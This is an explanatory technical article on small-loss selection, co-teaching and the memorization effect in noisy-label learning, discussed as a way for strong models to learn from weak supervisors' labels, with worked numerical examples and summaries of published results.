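# Small-loss selection and co-teaching for strong models trained on weak labels

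## Weak labels, strong students and the case for selecting by loss

Small-loss selection is a way to train a neural network when some labels are wrong and nobody has marked which. At each training step, the method keeps the examples whose labels agree best with the network's current predictions and leaves the others out of the update. Its best-known form is co-teaching, in which two networks choose examples for each other. Researchers developed these methods in the late 2010s, mostly for image classifiers whose labels came from crowd workers or web searches.

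The same difficulty arises in AI safety when a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor. A person overseeing a system that knows more than she does will sometimes mark a bad answer as good, and the system will then train on her mistake. If the system's loss early in training could expose such mistakes, she would not have to find them herself. Whether this works depends on what kinds of mistakes weak supervisors make and how a strong model learns from them.

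### The weak-to-strong setup

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) simulates this situation with a small model in place of the human. The experiments start with language models pretrained on a large body of text and finetune them, which means training them briefly on one task. The small model trains on true labels and becomes the weak supervisor. Its predictions on a fresh set of examples, some of them wrong, are the weak labels. A larger model, the strong student, then trains on the weak labels alone. Another copy of the larger model trains on true labels, and its score serves as a ceiling.

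Weak labels can be soft or hard. Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets into two-class tasks and used soft labels, which give the supervisor's probability for each class. On chess puzzles they used hard labels, which give one move per position without the supervisor's confidence in it.

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the setup with a half-billion-parameter supervisor and an eight-billion-parameter student. It split each dataset into four parts: one to train the supervisor, one to train the student, one to decide when to stop training the student, and one for testing. Only the first and last parts have true labels. Even the decision to stop relies on weak labels, because no better labels would be available in the situation the experiment imitates.

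The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student trained on its labels answers 72%, and the same model trained on true labels answers 80%. The gap is 20 points, the student has closed 12 of them, and the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as it would have with true labels, and a PGR of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, errors included, would score 0, as EleutherAI points out. Ordinary training pushes the student towards this imitation, which is one reason to look for a way to drop the wrong labels.

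PGR is still the standard measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a PGR of 0.23 for methods that two human researchers refined over seven days. A group of Claude agents reached 0.97 after five further days. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion.

PGR is measured from the supervisor's score and doesn't account for what the student could do before it saw any weak labels, so much of a high PGR can come from ability the student already had. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a similar fraction that starts from the student's own score before finetuning. In one of its comparisons, averaged over five question-answering benchmarks, the supervisor scores 52.6%. The student scores 79.4% before finetuning, 86.0% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 87.0% after training on true labels. The paper's fraction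 is 0.87 for the student trained on weak labels. The PGR formula gives 0.97 for the same student, and would give 0.78 for the student before any finetuning.

### Loss on a single example

A classifier assigns a probability to each possible class. The cross-entropy loss on one example with a hard label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to that label:

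loss = −ln p(given label)

| Student's probability for the given label | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 |

Training lowers the average of this quantity over the dataset, which is the standard objective given in Li and Zhu's (2024) survey, *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*. The formula does not include the true class. For example, a weak supervisor might label a clearly hostile film review "positive". If the student gives "positive" a probability of 0.1, its loss on this example is 2.30, and the high loss correctly indicates a labelling mistake. If the student later comes to agree with the supervisor and gives "positive" 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11, though the label is still wrong. Loss measures only how well the student agrees with the label at one moment in training, so some further reason is needed to treat a low loss as a sign that the label is correct.

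Soft labels make the loss slightly harder to interpret, because it becomes a sum over the classes weighted by the supervisor's probabilities. If the supervisor puts 0.7 on "positive" and 0.3 on "negative", the lowest possible loss is 0.61, reached when the student's probabilities match the supervisor's. A student that puts 0.9 on "positive" has a higher loss, 0.76, even if "positive" is right. If the supervisor instead puts 0.99 on one class, the lowest possible loss is about 0.06. Ranking soft-labelled examples by raw loss therefore partly ranks them by the supervisor's confidence.

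### Random and input-dependent label noise

Researchers call wrong labels "label noise", and the literature distinguishes kinds of noise by what the chance of an error depends on.

Random label noise depends at most on an example's true class, not on the particular input. In the simplest version, symmetric noise, the label changes with some probability ε to another class, and every other class is equally likely. A mislabelled photograph of a dog is as likely to be called "lorry" as "cat". In class-pair flips, all of a class's errors go to one fixed partner class. Li and Zhu mention handwritten digits in which experimenters relabel some 2s as 7s and some 3s as 8s. The 2s to change are still chosen at random, so a neatly written 2 is as likely to be relabelled as a scrawled one.

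Pair flips are much harder to handle than symmetric noise, and *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) illustrates why with five classes. Under symmetric noise at a rate of 50%, half of the examples of a class keep their correct label and each of the four wrong labels gets 12.5%, so the correct label leads by 37.5 percentage points. Under pair flips at 45%, the correct label keeps 55% and a single wrong label gets the other 45%, so the lead is only 10 points. When the rate of pair flips is above 50%, the wrong label is in the majority, and no method can recover the truth without some further assumption. With only two classes, the two kinds of noise are the same because there is only one wrong label.

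Label noise is input-dependent when some inputs are more likely to be mislabelled than others of the same class. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (Gu, Masotto and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of blurred images, which human labellers get wrong more often than sharp ones. The paper models random noise as p(y | y\*), where y is the assigned label and y\* is the true class, and input-dependent noise as p(y | x, y\*), where x is the input. It also lets the chance of error vary with the labeller.

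To produce such noise, Gu and colleagues train models on about half of a correctly labelled dataset and let those models label the rest, which is nearly how a weak supervisor is made. They compared the resulting labels with human labels for CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection of photographs. With 13% of labels wrong, the model-made labels were at a distance of 0.180 from the human ones on a measure that compares label distributions, against 0.196 for class-dependent random flips and 0.207 for symmetric flips. The order was the same at two higher error rates. The differences are in the expected direction but modest, and because only about 4.8% of the human labels were wrong to begin with, Gu and colleagues had to increase the human errors artificially to make the comparison.

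Weak labels have input-dependent noise. For example, a small model that judges film reviews largely by counting words of praise would label "dreadful from start to finish" correctly but get "I so wanted to love this wonderful cast" wrong, although both reviews are negative. Its errors would be concentrated on a certain type of input. Burns and colleagues describe their weak supervisors' errors this way and consider them much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Whether they are harder may depend on the task. Gu and colleagues found that, compared with random flips at the same error rate, their model-made labels tended to be harder for existing methods on two-class tasks and easier on tasks with many classes. All 22 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks have two classes.

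### Purity and coverage of correct labels

A selection method keeps some of the weakly labelled examples and discards the rest. Its purity is the share of kept examples whose labels are correct, and its coverage is the share of all correctly labelled examples that it keeps. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) call these label precision and label recall in their survey, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*.

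Suppose a weak supervisor labels 1,000 examples, 700 of them correctly. A selection method keeps 600 of the 1,000, and 540 of those have correct labels. Its purity is 540/600, or 0.90, and its coverage is 540/700, or 0.77. Any selection method has to beat random selection, which would keep 600 examples with a purity of about 0.70, the supervisor's accuracy, and a coverage of about 0.60.

A method can easily raise purity by discarding most of the data. For example, it might keep only 100 examples, 99 of them correctly labeled, for a purity of 0.99 and a coverage of 0.14. If a method keeps exactly as many examples as there are correct labels (700 here), purity and coverage are equal. Methods that set the forget rate (the share of examples to discard) to the share of wrong labels are meant to keep this number.

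Neither fraction records which correct labels went missing. A method could score well on both and still discard nearly every difficult question that the supervisor happened to answer correctly. Purity also varies widely between tasks, even for a single method. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report 0.98 on general-knowledge questions and 0.69 on a hard set of mathematics problems. (They pick labels with a separate small network that reads the supervisor's internal activations. The student's loss plays no part.)

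### The argument for selecting by loss

The case for small-loss selection depends on four premises, and Han and colleagues put forward a version of each when they introduced co-teaching.

1. *The student fits correct labels before wrong ones.* On a dataset with mixed labels, a network picks up clean and easy patterns in its first passes through the data and fits the wrong labels only later. The literature calls this the memorization effect.

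2. *An example's early loss therefore ranks the correctness of its label.* If the network has so far fitted mostly correct labels, then the examples with low loss should mostly be the correctly labelled ones. The small-loss criterion turns this into a rule: sort the examples by current loss and treat those at the low end as correct.

3. *A second network can catch the first one's selection mistakes.* A network that trains on its own selection also trains on whatever errors slipped into it, and these may then look even more trustworthy at the next round. Two networks with different random starting weights should let different errors through, so each can choose examples for the other. Han and colleagues compare this to students who overlook the mistakes in their own exam papers and spot them in a classmate's.

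4. *Training on the selected examples beats training on all of them.* Cleaner data should produce a better model, and the improvement should be large enough to make up for the examples that the method discards.

A network could fit correct labels sooner on average and still not rank examples reliably by loss, because the losses of correctly and incorrectly labelled examples could overlap too much for any cut-off to separate them. The claim that cleaner data makes a better student is partly independent of these claims about loss, since one can accept it and select the data by other means. Uzunoğlu and colleagues do this, and they regard weak-to-strong training as mainly a problem of data selection.

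Researchers still rely on this reasoning. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) applies it to labels from vision-language models, which take both images and text, and gives the link between low loss and correct labels as the key intuition. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) restates the case for selecting by low loss and for using a second network. It also objects that the user has to supply the forget rate and that the standard rule ignores that one class may contain far more wrong labels than another.

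All four premises come mainly from work on image classifiers trained from scratch on labels that the experimenters had flipped. Han and colleagues tested co-teaching on handwritten digits and two collections of small photographs. They used a nine-layer network with random starting weights, flipped 20%, 45% or 50% of the labels according to a fixed table of probabilities, and assumed that the method knew the flip rate. Song and colleagues describe such image benchmarks as the usual test, alongside a smaller number of image collections with naturally occurring errors, in which an estimated 8% to 38.5% of labels are wrong. Their survey also lists working without pretraining as one of the properties a good method should have. By contrast, the strong student in the weak-to-strong setup is a pretrained language model, and its wrong labels come from another one.

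## The memorization effect: why clean labels tend to be fitted first

The case for small-loss selection starts from the memorization effect. Partway through training, a network may predict the true class of a mislabelled training example, the wrong label in the dataset, or some other class. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, call the share of mislabelled examples predicted as the true class the retained fraction and the share predicted as the wrong label the memorized fraction. With two classes, every mislabelled example is either retained or memorized. The memorization effect is that, for some stretch early in training, the network agrees with most of the correct labels while the memorized fraction is still close to zero.

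People often conflate two claims about memorization. The ordering claim is that the network fits correct labels earlier than wrong ones. The harm claim is that fitting the wrong labels later makes the network less accurate on new data than it was before. Either claim could be true without the other, but a single training run can seem to establish both, because accuracy on new data often peaks before the network fits the wrong labels and falls afterwards. Small-loss selection can find wrong labels only if the ordering claim is true, while whether the harm claim is true affects how much leaving those labels out can help.

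Fitting a label is also not quite the same as memorizing it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, set out a definition by Feldman that compares networks trained with and without the example in question:

memorization of (x, y) = Pr[network predicts y for x, trained with (x, y)] − Pr[network predicts y for x, trained without (x, y)]

Suppose networks trained on a mislabelled photograph reproduce its wrong label 95% of the time, and networks that never saw it give that label 5% of the time. The score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the networks trained on the photograph have memorized its label. An ordinary, correctly labelled photograph might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, because networks can learn to predict its label from the other examples. A wrong label can also have a low score if the other examples lead the network to predict it. The network can fit such a label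 without memorizing it, so the memorization effect gives no reason to expect the label to be fitted late.

### Random labels and shared patterns

Interest in the order in which networks fit labels grew out of the finding that they can eventually fit even random ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced each label in the CIFAR-10 photograph dataset, with probability p, with a class drawn at random. They then trained image networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, including p = 1, where the labels have no relation to the images. Once fitting began, it finished quickly. On new images, the error rate approached 90% as p approached 1, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

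Once a network has fitted every label, its loss is near zero on both correct and wrong labels, so the final loss cannot be used to distinguish them. Any usable signal has to come from earlier in training.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared how networks learn real data with how they learn noise, for instance after replacing some of the training images with random values. They trained perceptrons, plain networks in which each unit connects to every unit of the next layer, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They also trained convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, on CIFAR-10. Training proceeded differently on real data and on noise, and the networks learned simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorized individual ones. Some regularization techniques, which restrain a network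 during training, hindered memorization without reducing the network's ability to learn real data.

This finding is about patterns, so it applies to correct labels only to the extent that they follow shared patterns and wrong labels do not. The network may have to memorize a correct label on a very unusual example, because few other examples share its pattern. Wei and colleagues report evidence that memorizing rare, atypical examples improves performance on similar rare cases. Late fitting is therefore a sign that a label is hard to predict from the others, but the label may still be correct.

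### The gradient argument

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) reports the effect in ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, but it eventually memorized their wrong labels.

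To explain the switch, they analysed a model simple enough for a proof. The data form two round clouds of points in a space of d dimensions, one cloud per class, centred at v and −v. Each label keeps its true value with probability 1 − Δ and otherwise comes from a coin flip, so a share of about Δ/2 is wrong. A linear classifier gives each point xᵢ a probability pᵢ of belonging to the class at v. The given label yᵢ is 1 for that class and 0 for the other. Gradient descent then moves the classifier's weights in the direction

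(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ

Each training example moves the weights along its own input vector, in proportion to the gap between its label and the model's prediction.

At the start, every pᵢ is close to 0.5, so every example pushes with a strength of about 0.5. A correctly labelled point near v pushes the weights towards v. A correctly labelled point near −v does the same, since its gap is −0.5 and its position is close to −v. Mislabelled points push the opposite way. If 60 of every 100 labels are correct, the pushes towards v add up to 30 and the pushes against it to 20. The net push is 10, compared with 50 if all the labels were correct. The noise slows learning to a fifth of its speed and leaves the direction almost unchanged. (The scatter of individual points around the two centres mostly averages out.)

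Mislabelled points lie in the same clouds as correctly labelled ones, so a classifier whose weights line up with v predicts their true classes. Liu and colleagues prove that accuracy on the mislabelled points, measured against the true classes, rises from about 50% to over 99.99% in this early phase. The proof requires the clouds to be narrow enough for the given noise rate.

But correctly labelled examples push the classifier less as it learns to fit them. Suppose it gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on every example. Each correctly labelled example then pushes with strength 0.4, and each mislabelled one with strength 0.6. With 60 correctly labelled examples and 40 mislabelled ones, both totals are 24, so the pushes cancel along the shared direction. At this point the loss is 0.51 on a correctly labelled example and 0.92 on a mislabelled one, the kind of gap small-loss selection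 relies on.

That leaves each point's random offset from the centre of its cloud. In many dimensions, these offsets point in nearly unrelated directions, so the classifier can use one point's offset to fit its wrong label while barely changing its predictions for the others. The mislabelled points now push the weights harder than the correctly labelled ones do, so the weights move to fit their labels. When 40% of labels are wrong, the theorem applies if d is between 0.6n and n, where n is the number of examples. Under that condition, the classifier eventually fits every label, including the wrong ones.

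The gradient for a deep network has a similar form, with the same gap between prediction and label multiplied by a matrix that depends on the network and the input. Liu and colleagues infer that label noise affects deep networks in the same way, though their proof covers only the linear case. The argument also assumes that the wrong labels are random. If the mislabelled points were all on one side of their cloud, they would share another direction that the classifier could learn, and the proof doesn't rule out learning it early. The argument further assumes that the classifier's initial predictions are near 0.5, which may not be true of a pretrained model.

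*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes a related analysis that leads to the same order. Saxe and colleagues studied deep networks with no nonlinear units, trained on squared error, and found that they learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first. Noise shows up as many weak correlations, so the networks memorize it late.

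Liu and colleagues conclude that a good method should do two things: keep the pushes from correctly labelled examples from fading, and cancel the pushes from mislabelled ones. Small-loss selection does only the latter. It drops the examples with large gaps, but the examples that it keeps are ones the network already predicts well, so their gradients are small and learning is slow. Liu and colleagues add that the kept examples may not be varied enough for the network to do well on new data. Their own method keeps all the examples and adds a term to the loss:

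(λ/n) Σ log(1 − ⟨pᵢ, tᵢ⟩)

Here pᵢ is the network's current vector of class probabilities for example i, tᵢ is a target vector computed from its past predictions, ⟨pᵢ, tᵢ⟩ is their inner product, and the constant λ sets the weight of the term. The term is lower when current and past predictions agree, so minimizing it keeps the network close to its early predictions. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 40% flipped labels, this prevented the memorization that ordinary training produced. The method depends on the ordering claim as much as selection does, because the targets are useful only if the early predictions were mostly right.

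### A guarantee for early stopping

Early stopping means ending training before the network has fitted everything it could. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, this makes training robust to wrong labels in networks with far more parameters than training examples. In the first few steps of gradient descent, while the weights are still near their starting values, the network fits essentially only the correct labels. To fit the wrong ones, the weights have to move far from those values, which takes many more steps.

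The guarantee holds even when a constant fraction of the labels are wrong, so the noise doesn't have to shrink as the dataset grows. It assumes a particular mathematical model of the data, and Liu and colleagues note that it concerns least-squares regression (fitting numerical targets by squared error), not classification with the cross-entropy loss. Within its assumptions, the result strongly supports the ordering claim. It gives less support to the harm claim, because proving that the early network has ignored the wrong labels doesn't show how much accuracy a later network loses by fitting them.

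### Timing in a small network

Baygorrea and Gomes give unusually detailed timings for both claims. They trained a perceptron with two hidden layers and about 670,000 parameters on the 60,000 MNIST training images. They gave a fixed share of the images in each class a wrong label, drawn evenly from the other nine digits. At each noise rate, they ran training ten times for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded the network's prediction for every image after each epoch.

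| Wrong labels | Mislabelled images predicted as their true class at epoch 5 | Epoch at which 10% are memorized | Epoch at which 50% are memorized | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 11.0 | 18.2 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 12.0 | 20.1 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 11.8 | 20.9 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 10.3 | 23.2 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

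At epoch 5 the network had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels at any of these rates. Even when 80% of the labels were wrong, it predicted the true digit for most of the mislabelled images. This was possible because each digit's images still carried the correct label more often than any other (20% of the images, against about 9% for each wrong digit). Memorization began around epochs 10 to 12, after test accuracy had peaked between epochs 3 and 6.

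The ordering was also clear for individual examples. With losses averaged over the first ten epochs, the mislabelled image had a higher loss than the correctly labelled one in 99.9% of random pairs at a 20% noise rate, and in 97.7% at 80%. Averaging over fifty epochs, by which time the network had memorized many of the wrong labels, lowered the figure at the 80% noise rate to 72.2%.

In further runs, Baygorrea and Gomes gave the noise a pattern by relabelling 40% of each digit as the next digit up, with 9 becoming 0. After one epoch, the network predicted the wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images. Hardly any of this was memorization. The network predicted the next digit for some images in each class whether or not they were mislabelled, which alone accounts for 19 of the 21 percentage points. After correction for such chance agreement, the memorized fraction reached 10% at epoch 6.9,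 compared with epoch 12.0 when the same share of errors was spread evenly. The pattern therefore shortened the useful window, and within that window it gave some wrong labels a low loss even though the network had not memorized them.

At a 40% noise rate, the network lost about 30 points of test accuracy between its best epoch and its last. None of the runs in the table fitted all of the noisy labels, so those runs alone can't rule out a later recovery. A variant trained with stochastic gradient descent instead did fit them all (to 99.9%) around epochs 113 to 122. Averaged over the four noise rates, it still finished 39.8 points below its best accuracy, about the same drop as in the main runs. The study covers one small architecture on MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images, always with artificial noise.

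### Networks that fit wrong labels without losing accuracy

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that much larger and deeper networks behave differently. Their training set has 7,000 CIFAR-10 images. Of these, 5,600 are cats and dogs with correct labels, and the other 1,400 are automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" by a coin flip. Nothing in a picture of a car predicts its label, so the network can fit these labels only by memorizing them. They measure test accuracy on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs.

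They compared shallow convolutional networks with deeper ones, at sizes from about one parameter per training image to about a hundred. The smaller and shallower networks showed the usual pattern, in which accuracy on cats and dogs eventually declined as the networks memorized the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks showed almost no decline. They reached their best test accuracy after fitting all 1,400 random labels, so stopping early would have gained almost nothing.

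Automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network might memorize them without disturbing what it has learned about the animals. To test this possibility, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová put the random labels on 1,400 additional images of cats and dogs instead. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks still reached their best accuracy after fitting all the random labels, although some architectures then showed a visible decline. With a more standard training recipe (cross-entropy loss, randomly cropped and mirrored images, a scheduled learning rate), all five architectures stayed close to their best accuracy.

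This control is milder than it sounds, because a coin flip between two classes gives the correct label half the time. Only about 700 of the 7,000 labels, or 10%, were wrong. The experiments that raised the share of random labels as high as 80% put them on images of automobiles. The perceptron lost 12 points at its lowest noise rate, where 20% of labels were wrong. It is also a shallow network, with about eleven parameters per training image, and among convolutional networks it was the shallow ones that lost accuracy. The two studies are therefore compatible. Depth and size seem to matter a good deal to whether late fitting does harm, but neither study shows how well a deep network holds up when 40% of the labels within its own classes are wrong.

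These results challenge the harm claim but not the ordering claim. They give the ordering claim little new support, because Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tracked test accuracy and the fitting of the random labels but did not separately record when the networks fitted the correctly labelled training images.

They also worked out a case in which they could prove when early stopping helps. A share ε of the training labels are coin flips and the rest follow one linear rule. The learner is a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, using a fixed similarity function called the kernel. When the inputs have many dimensions, the kernel behaves like the sum of two parts. A linear part of strength μ₁ picks up the shared rule. The other part, of strength μ⋆, acts on each training example separately, so it can absorb an odd label with little direct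 effect on predictions for new inputs. Accuracy on new data improves all the way to a perfect fit of the training labels if

μ₁/μ⋆ ≤ [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

and otherwise peaks earlier and then declines. A kernel with a ratio of 0.73, for example, benefits from early stopping only when more than about 26% of the labels are random. The size of the training set does not affect this threshold. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not claim that deep networks learn a representation of this kind, and how they come to behave as they do is still unexplained.

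The kernel model also shows that the ordering can depend on where training starts. In one simulation that started from large random predictions, the method had fitted 99% of the random labels before its accuracy on new data stopped improving.

Removing wrong labels can still help even if fitting them late does no harm, because the harm claim compares two moments in the same training run, whereas selection changes the data. The perceptron's best accuracy, reached before it memorized anything, was 98.6% with clean labels and 96.5% with 40% of them wrong, so wrong labels lowered accuracy even at the best stopping time. The same is true in the kernel model. With 1.5 training examples per input dimension and 20% random labels, the lowest error that any kernel can reach at any stopping time is about 27%, according to the model's formula. Deleting the randomly labelled examples leaves 1.2 examples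 per dimension, all correctly labelled, and reduces the lowest reachable error to about 24%. That gain assumes a selection method that removes every randomly labelled example and keeps all the others.

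## The small-loss criterion: when a low loss indicates a correct label

The memorization effect describes averages over groups of examples, but a selection method has to classify each example individually. Even when correct and wrong labels have different average losses, their losses can overlap so much that a single example's loss is a poor guide to whether its label is correct.

Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, measured such an overlap in a small classifier trained to diagnose skin lesions from a pretrained model's fixed image features. When they changed 40% of the labels to similar-looking diagnoses, the mean loss was 1.23 on correct labels and 1.62 on wrong ones, and the two distributions shared 61% of their area. With that much overlap, the percentage of correct labels that a loss-based rule keeps can exceed the percentage of wrong ones it keeps by at most 39 points. If the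 losses followed bell curves with the reported spreads, a randomly chosen wrong label would have a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one only about 65% of the time. The figure for Baygorrea and Gomes's handwritten digits was 99.9% when 20% of the labels were wrong.

Li and Wang conclude that the small-loss criterion "fundamentally fails" in this setting, but their results don't support a claim that strong. Among the 40.7% of examples with the lowest loss, 82.2% had correct labels, compared with 60% in the whole dataset. When they kept about 60% of the examples, the share with correct labels fell to 68.4%, so the ranking was useful for the lowest-loss examples but close to useless beyond them.

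### The criterion and its near neighbours

Let ℓᵢ(t) be the student's loss on example i at training step t. The small-loss criterion treats the example's label as correct if ℓᵢ(t) ≤ c. The user can set the cut-off c directly or set a forget rate that determines it. With a forget rate of 25%, for example, c is the loss that separates the 75% of examples with the lowest losses from the rest.

Selection usually starts after a warm-up on all the examples. According to *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025), selection gets worse if the warm-up is too short, because the network has not yet fitted correct labels, or too long, because the network can overfit wrong ones.

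*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes criteria like small loss by three choices: whether the network has trained on the example it evaluates, how to measure its disagreement with the label, and how to combine measurements from different epochs. Co-teaching evaluates examples that the network trains on, measures disagreement by cross-entropy, and uses only the latest measurement.

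The weak supervisor's confidence is the probability it assigned to its own label. This probability is fixed before the student starts training, and the supervisor can be 99% confident in a hard label on which the student's loss is high.

How fast an example's loss falls is also separate from how low the loss is at a given epoch. *Late Stopping* (2023) ranks examples by the number of epochs the network needs before it predicts the given label. If two examples both have a loss of 0.3 at epoch 10, the small-loss criterion treats them the same, but *Late Stopping* ranks them differently if the network began to predict one label at epoch 2 and the other at epoch 9.

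Agreement depends only on whether the label is the student's top prediction. Loss also reflects how strongly the student favours the label, which can help identify correct labels. Li and Wang compared the two signals, keeping the same number of examples with each. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, 82.2% of the labels that the classifier agreed with were correct, compared with 95.2% of the lowest-loss labels. With flips to similar diagnoses, the figures were 79.2% and 82.2%. (The 95.2% is higher than the overlap they report for random flips would allow, so they probably took the two measurements from different models or at different points in training.) They still prefer agreement for their own method, partly because it needs no estimate of the share of wrong labels.

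### The dividing line at ln 2

In a two-class task with hard labels, agreement corresponds to an exact value of the loss. The student favours the weak label when it gives that label a probability above one half, and

p > 1/2 is equivalent to −ln p < ln 2 ≈ 0.693

A cut-off at ln 2 therefore keeps exactly the labels that the student would have chosen itself, so the student and the supervisor are either both right or both wrong on each one. A lower cut-off also requires the student to be more confident. At 0.105, for instance, the student must give a label a probability of at least 0.9. A higher cut-off also admits labels that the student mildly disagrees with.

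With soft labels, a loss below ln 2 still means that the student favours the same class as the supervisor, but a loss above ln 2 does not always mean that they disagree. In the earlier soft-label example, the student agreed with the supervisor but had a loss of 0.76.

With hard labels and more than two classes, a loss below ln 2 guarantees that the student's top prediction agrees with the label, and a loss above the logarithm of the number of classes guarantees that it doesn't. Between these values, the loss alone doesn't determine whether they agree. Suppose there are ten classes and the student gives the label a probability of 0.3, for a loss of 1.20. The label is the student's top prediction if the other 0.7 is spread evenly over the remaining classes, but not if a single other class gets 0.6.

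### Purity against coverage in 1,000 weak labels

Suppose a weak supervisor labels 1,000 examples and 250 of the labels are wrong. A loss cut-off keeps 80% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 600 + 50 = 650 examples. Purity is 600/650, or 92.3%, and coverage is 80%. If the task has two classes and the cut-off is ln 2, these numbers also give the student's accuracy. The student agrees with 600 correct labels and disagrees with 200 wrong ones, so its predictions are right on 800 of the 1,000 examples.

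The purity of the selected labels depends on the supervisor's accuracy as well as on the selection. Before selection, the ratio of correct to wrong labels is 3:1. The cut-off keeps correct labels at four times the rate of wrong ones, which raises the ratio to 12:1. If the supervisor had been only 60% accurate, the same cut-off would have raised the ratio from 1.5:1 to 6:1, for a purity of 85.7%.

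Of the 350 examples the method discards, 150 (43%) have correct labels. In this example, a low loss is good evidence that a label is correct, but a high loss is weak evidence that it is wrong. *Late Stopping* makes the same objection to using large losses to find mislabelled examples. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports a related result for data used to align language models. Flipping the labels of the 40% of examples with the highest loss, which were suspected to be wrong, did not remove the drop in performance that came with training on difficult examples. This does not rule out labelling errors among the difficult examples, because flipping all the labels would have made the correct ones wrong while fixing the wrong ones.

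To see the effect of moving the cut-off, assume the losses on correct and wrong labels follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that one cut-off gives the 80% and 20% above.

| Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Examples kept | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 12 | 387 | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| 600 | 50 | 650 | 92.3% | 80.0% |
| 668 | 82 | 750 | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| 713 | 121 | 834 | 85.5% | 95.1% |
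| 750 | 250 | 1,000 | 75.0% | 100.0% |

A forget rate equal to the true share of wrong labels keeps 750 examples, 82 of which are still mislabelled. As the forget rate rises, more correct labels are discarded for each wrong one removed. Going from 834 examples to 750 removes 39 wrong labels and 45 correct ones, while going from 650 to 387 removes 38 wrong labels and 225 correct ones. Changing the cut-off only trades coverage against purity, and improving both would require a ranking that better separates correct labels from wrong ones.

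### When the ranking is provably right

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, give conditions under which every correct label has a lower loss than every wrong label of the same name. They assume that each input has one true class and that the noise depends only on this class. They write Tᵢⱼ for the probability that an example of class i receives the label j, and they require, for every class i and every other class j,

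Tᵢᵢ > Tᵢⱼ and Tᵢᵢ > Tⱼᵢ

The left-hand condition means that examples of class i receive their correct label more often than any other single label. The right-hand condition means that examples of class i receive label i more often than examples of any other class do. Gui and colleagues call noise that meets both conditions diagonally dominant.

They also assume an ideal network, which has reached the lowest possible expected cross-entropy loss on the noisy data. The proof then has four steps:

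1. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities match the actual frequencies of the labels, so the ideal network gives label j the probability that an input like x receives label j.
2. Because the noise depends only on the true class, this probability is Tᵢⱼ for every input of class i.
3. The loss is therefore −ln Tⱼⱼ on a correct label j, and −ln Tᵢⱼ on a label j that belongs to an example of class i.
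4. Since Tⱼⱼ is larger than Tᵢⱼ, the correct label has the lower loss.

Suppose the supervisor labels 80% of positive film reviews and 30% of negative ones "positive". The ideal network then gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 for any positive review and 0.3 for any negative one. Its loss is 0.22 on a correct "positive" label and 1.20 on a wrong one. For the label "negative", the losses are 0.36 and 1.61. With two classes and diagonal dominance, the ideal network's loss is always below ln 2 on correct labels and above ln 2 on wrong ones.

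A real network will not match the ideal one, so Gui and colleagues also prove a version that allows for error. The order still holds if all of the network's probabilities are within a margin of (Tⱼⱼ − Tᵢⱼ)/2 of the ideal ones. In the film example, the margin is (0.8 − 0.3)/2 = 0.25. They expect only some examples to meet this condition in practice, but a method could still use it to select a small clean subset. In their experiments, networks trained on more of the data, and so presumably closer to the ideal, showed a wider gap in loss and produced purer selections.

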